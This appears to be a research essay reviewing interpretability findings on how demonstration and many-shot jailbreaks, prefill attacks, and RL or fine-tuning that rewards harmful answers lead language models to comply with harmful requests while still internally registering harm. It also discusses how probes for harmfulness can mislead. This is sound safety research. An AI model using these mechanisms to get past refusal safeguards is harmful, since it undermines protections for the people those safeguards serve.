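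In the early layers, correct and incorrect examples led to similar accuracy. Accuracy then diverged sharply at a "critical layer", which in the model GPT-J was usually between layers 13 and 14. With incorrect examples, GPT-J's predictions from its first 16 layers were more accurate than its final answers on all but one dataset.

They traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Certain heads in the later layers attended to the labels of similar examples and copied them. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones by 38.9%, averaged over 14 datasets. Removing five random heads had little effect.

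If demonstration jailbreaks work in a similar way, the early layers might register a request as harmful before later ones copy the assistant's compliance from the examples. The harmfulness signal could then stay high while refusal fell. The heads that Halawi and colleagues found were also sensitive to similarity: when the model had to classify "beet", they attended to the incorrect labels of other vegetables. Similar heads in a jailbreak might attend most to examples from the target's own category, which would make matched examples more effective. Heads that copied compliance from any harmful request would not give matched examples this advantage.

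This comparison is speculative because the study did not test jailbreaks. The models only had to choose a label, which is much simpler than writing a harmful answer, and most had no instruction training. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found two further groups of heads involved in handling false examples. It also found that the kind of heads that copy false labels contribute to useful abilities, such as solving a cipher. Copying from bad examples may therefore depend on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning.

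### Models altered to comply

Models can still explicitly recognize a request as harmful while reliably answering it. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its jailbreaks change the model's weights rather than its prompt, so the results don't show that demonstrations in a prompt have the same effect.

One method used reinforcement learning to reward models for harmful answers. The resulting models answered almost every harmful request, but when asked to judge those requests, they rated them as violating safety policy about as strongly as the original models did. Models fine-tuned to imitate harmful answers were just as compliant, but they became far worse at recognising the requests as harmful.

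Kabir and Tiganj then instructed the models to reflect on safety before answering. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness of the reinforcement-trained models' answers fell from 5.00 to 1.00 for Qwen and to 2.70 for Llama. They argue that the instruction worked on these models because they could still recognize harm, and that it had little effect on the fine-tuned models because they no longer could.

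That is true of the fine-tuned Qwen, whose score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. But the fine-tuned Llama's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than the reinforcement-trained Llama's. So a response to the reflection prompt does not reliably show that a model had recognized harm all along. The model's direct judgements of the requests are better evidence of whether it had.

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed its internal harmfulness signal. This seems to conflict with the collapse that Kabir and Tiganj saw in their fine-tuned models. Differences in training could explain the conflict, or the signal might remain but the model no longer uses it when asked for a judgement. The comparison between demonstrations and fine-tuning in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* doesn't settle whether a model still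 recognises harmful requests during a demonstration attack, because the fine-tuning results are mixed.

### A readable signal need not be used

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's decision. Halawi and colleagues note that probes often reach high accuracy easily, because activations contain so many numbers that a classifier can usually find some pattern that fits. They consider the logit lens more meaningful because it reads activations in the form the model uses to produce an answer.

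*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives an example of a signal that can be read from a model but doesn't control its behaviour. It studied an attack in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, and measured how well different directions separated refusal from compliance when harm was held constant. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the refusal direction scored 0.648, hardly better than the harmfulness direction at 0.640, and the best single direction scored 0.727. Adding the refusal direction during a strong attack restored no refusals at any strength tested.

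This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that one direction controls refusal. The attack may matter, since a model that has already begun to comply could be harder to return to refusing. The paper attributes the result to refusal being spread over many directions. If so, measuring one refusal score during a demonstration attack might miss much of what changes.

A low score can mislead too, because information about harm could remain in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. Kirch and colleagues found that changing activations using non-linear probes affected jailbreak success more reliably than using linear ones. The information could also appear at a different token. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that reading only the last token, or an average over the whole sequence, was not enough to detect jailbreaks robustly.

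### Short prompts and long ones

Researchers usually fit harmfulness directions on single requests, but a demonstration attack may put thousands of tokens before the target request. This long context could change every activation, whether or not the request is harmful.

Suppose a probe gives harmful requests an average score of 4 and harmless ones 0 when they appear on their own, and it classifies anything above 2 as harmful. If a long prompt lowers every score by 3, the averages become 1 and −3, and the probe will classify both kinds of request as harmless. The difference between them is still 4, however, and the model may distinguish them as well as before.

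A better measure is the gap between harmful and harmless requests after the same n examples:

D(n) = mean s(harmful, n) − mean s(harmless, n)

If D(n) shrinks, the direction separates harmful from harmless requests less well. If D(n) stays the same while both averages fall, the context has lowered the scores without affecting that separation. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tracks only a harmful request, which is part of why the drift it measures is hard to interpret.

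The same comparison would help with the opposite error, where the harmfulness score is high because of the harmful examples earlier in the prompt rather than the target request. Activations at the target request may still carry information about those examples, which could raise the score even for a question about baking.

Asking the model whether the request could cause harm doesn't require fitting a direction, but the examples can affect the answer too. After dozens of exchanges in which an assistant ignores harm, the model might output "No" because that fits the assistant's earlier behavior, or it might answer the harmful request instead of the question. Before treating the answer as a measure of harm recognition, researchers would need to ask the same question about harmless requests, and about harmful requests that follow benign examples.
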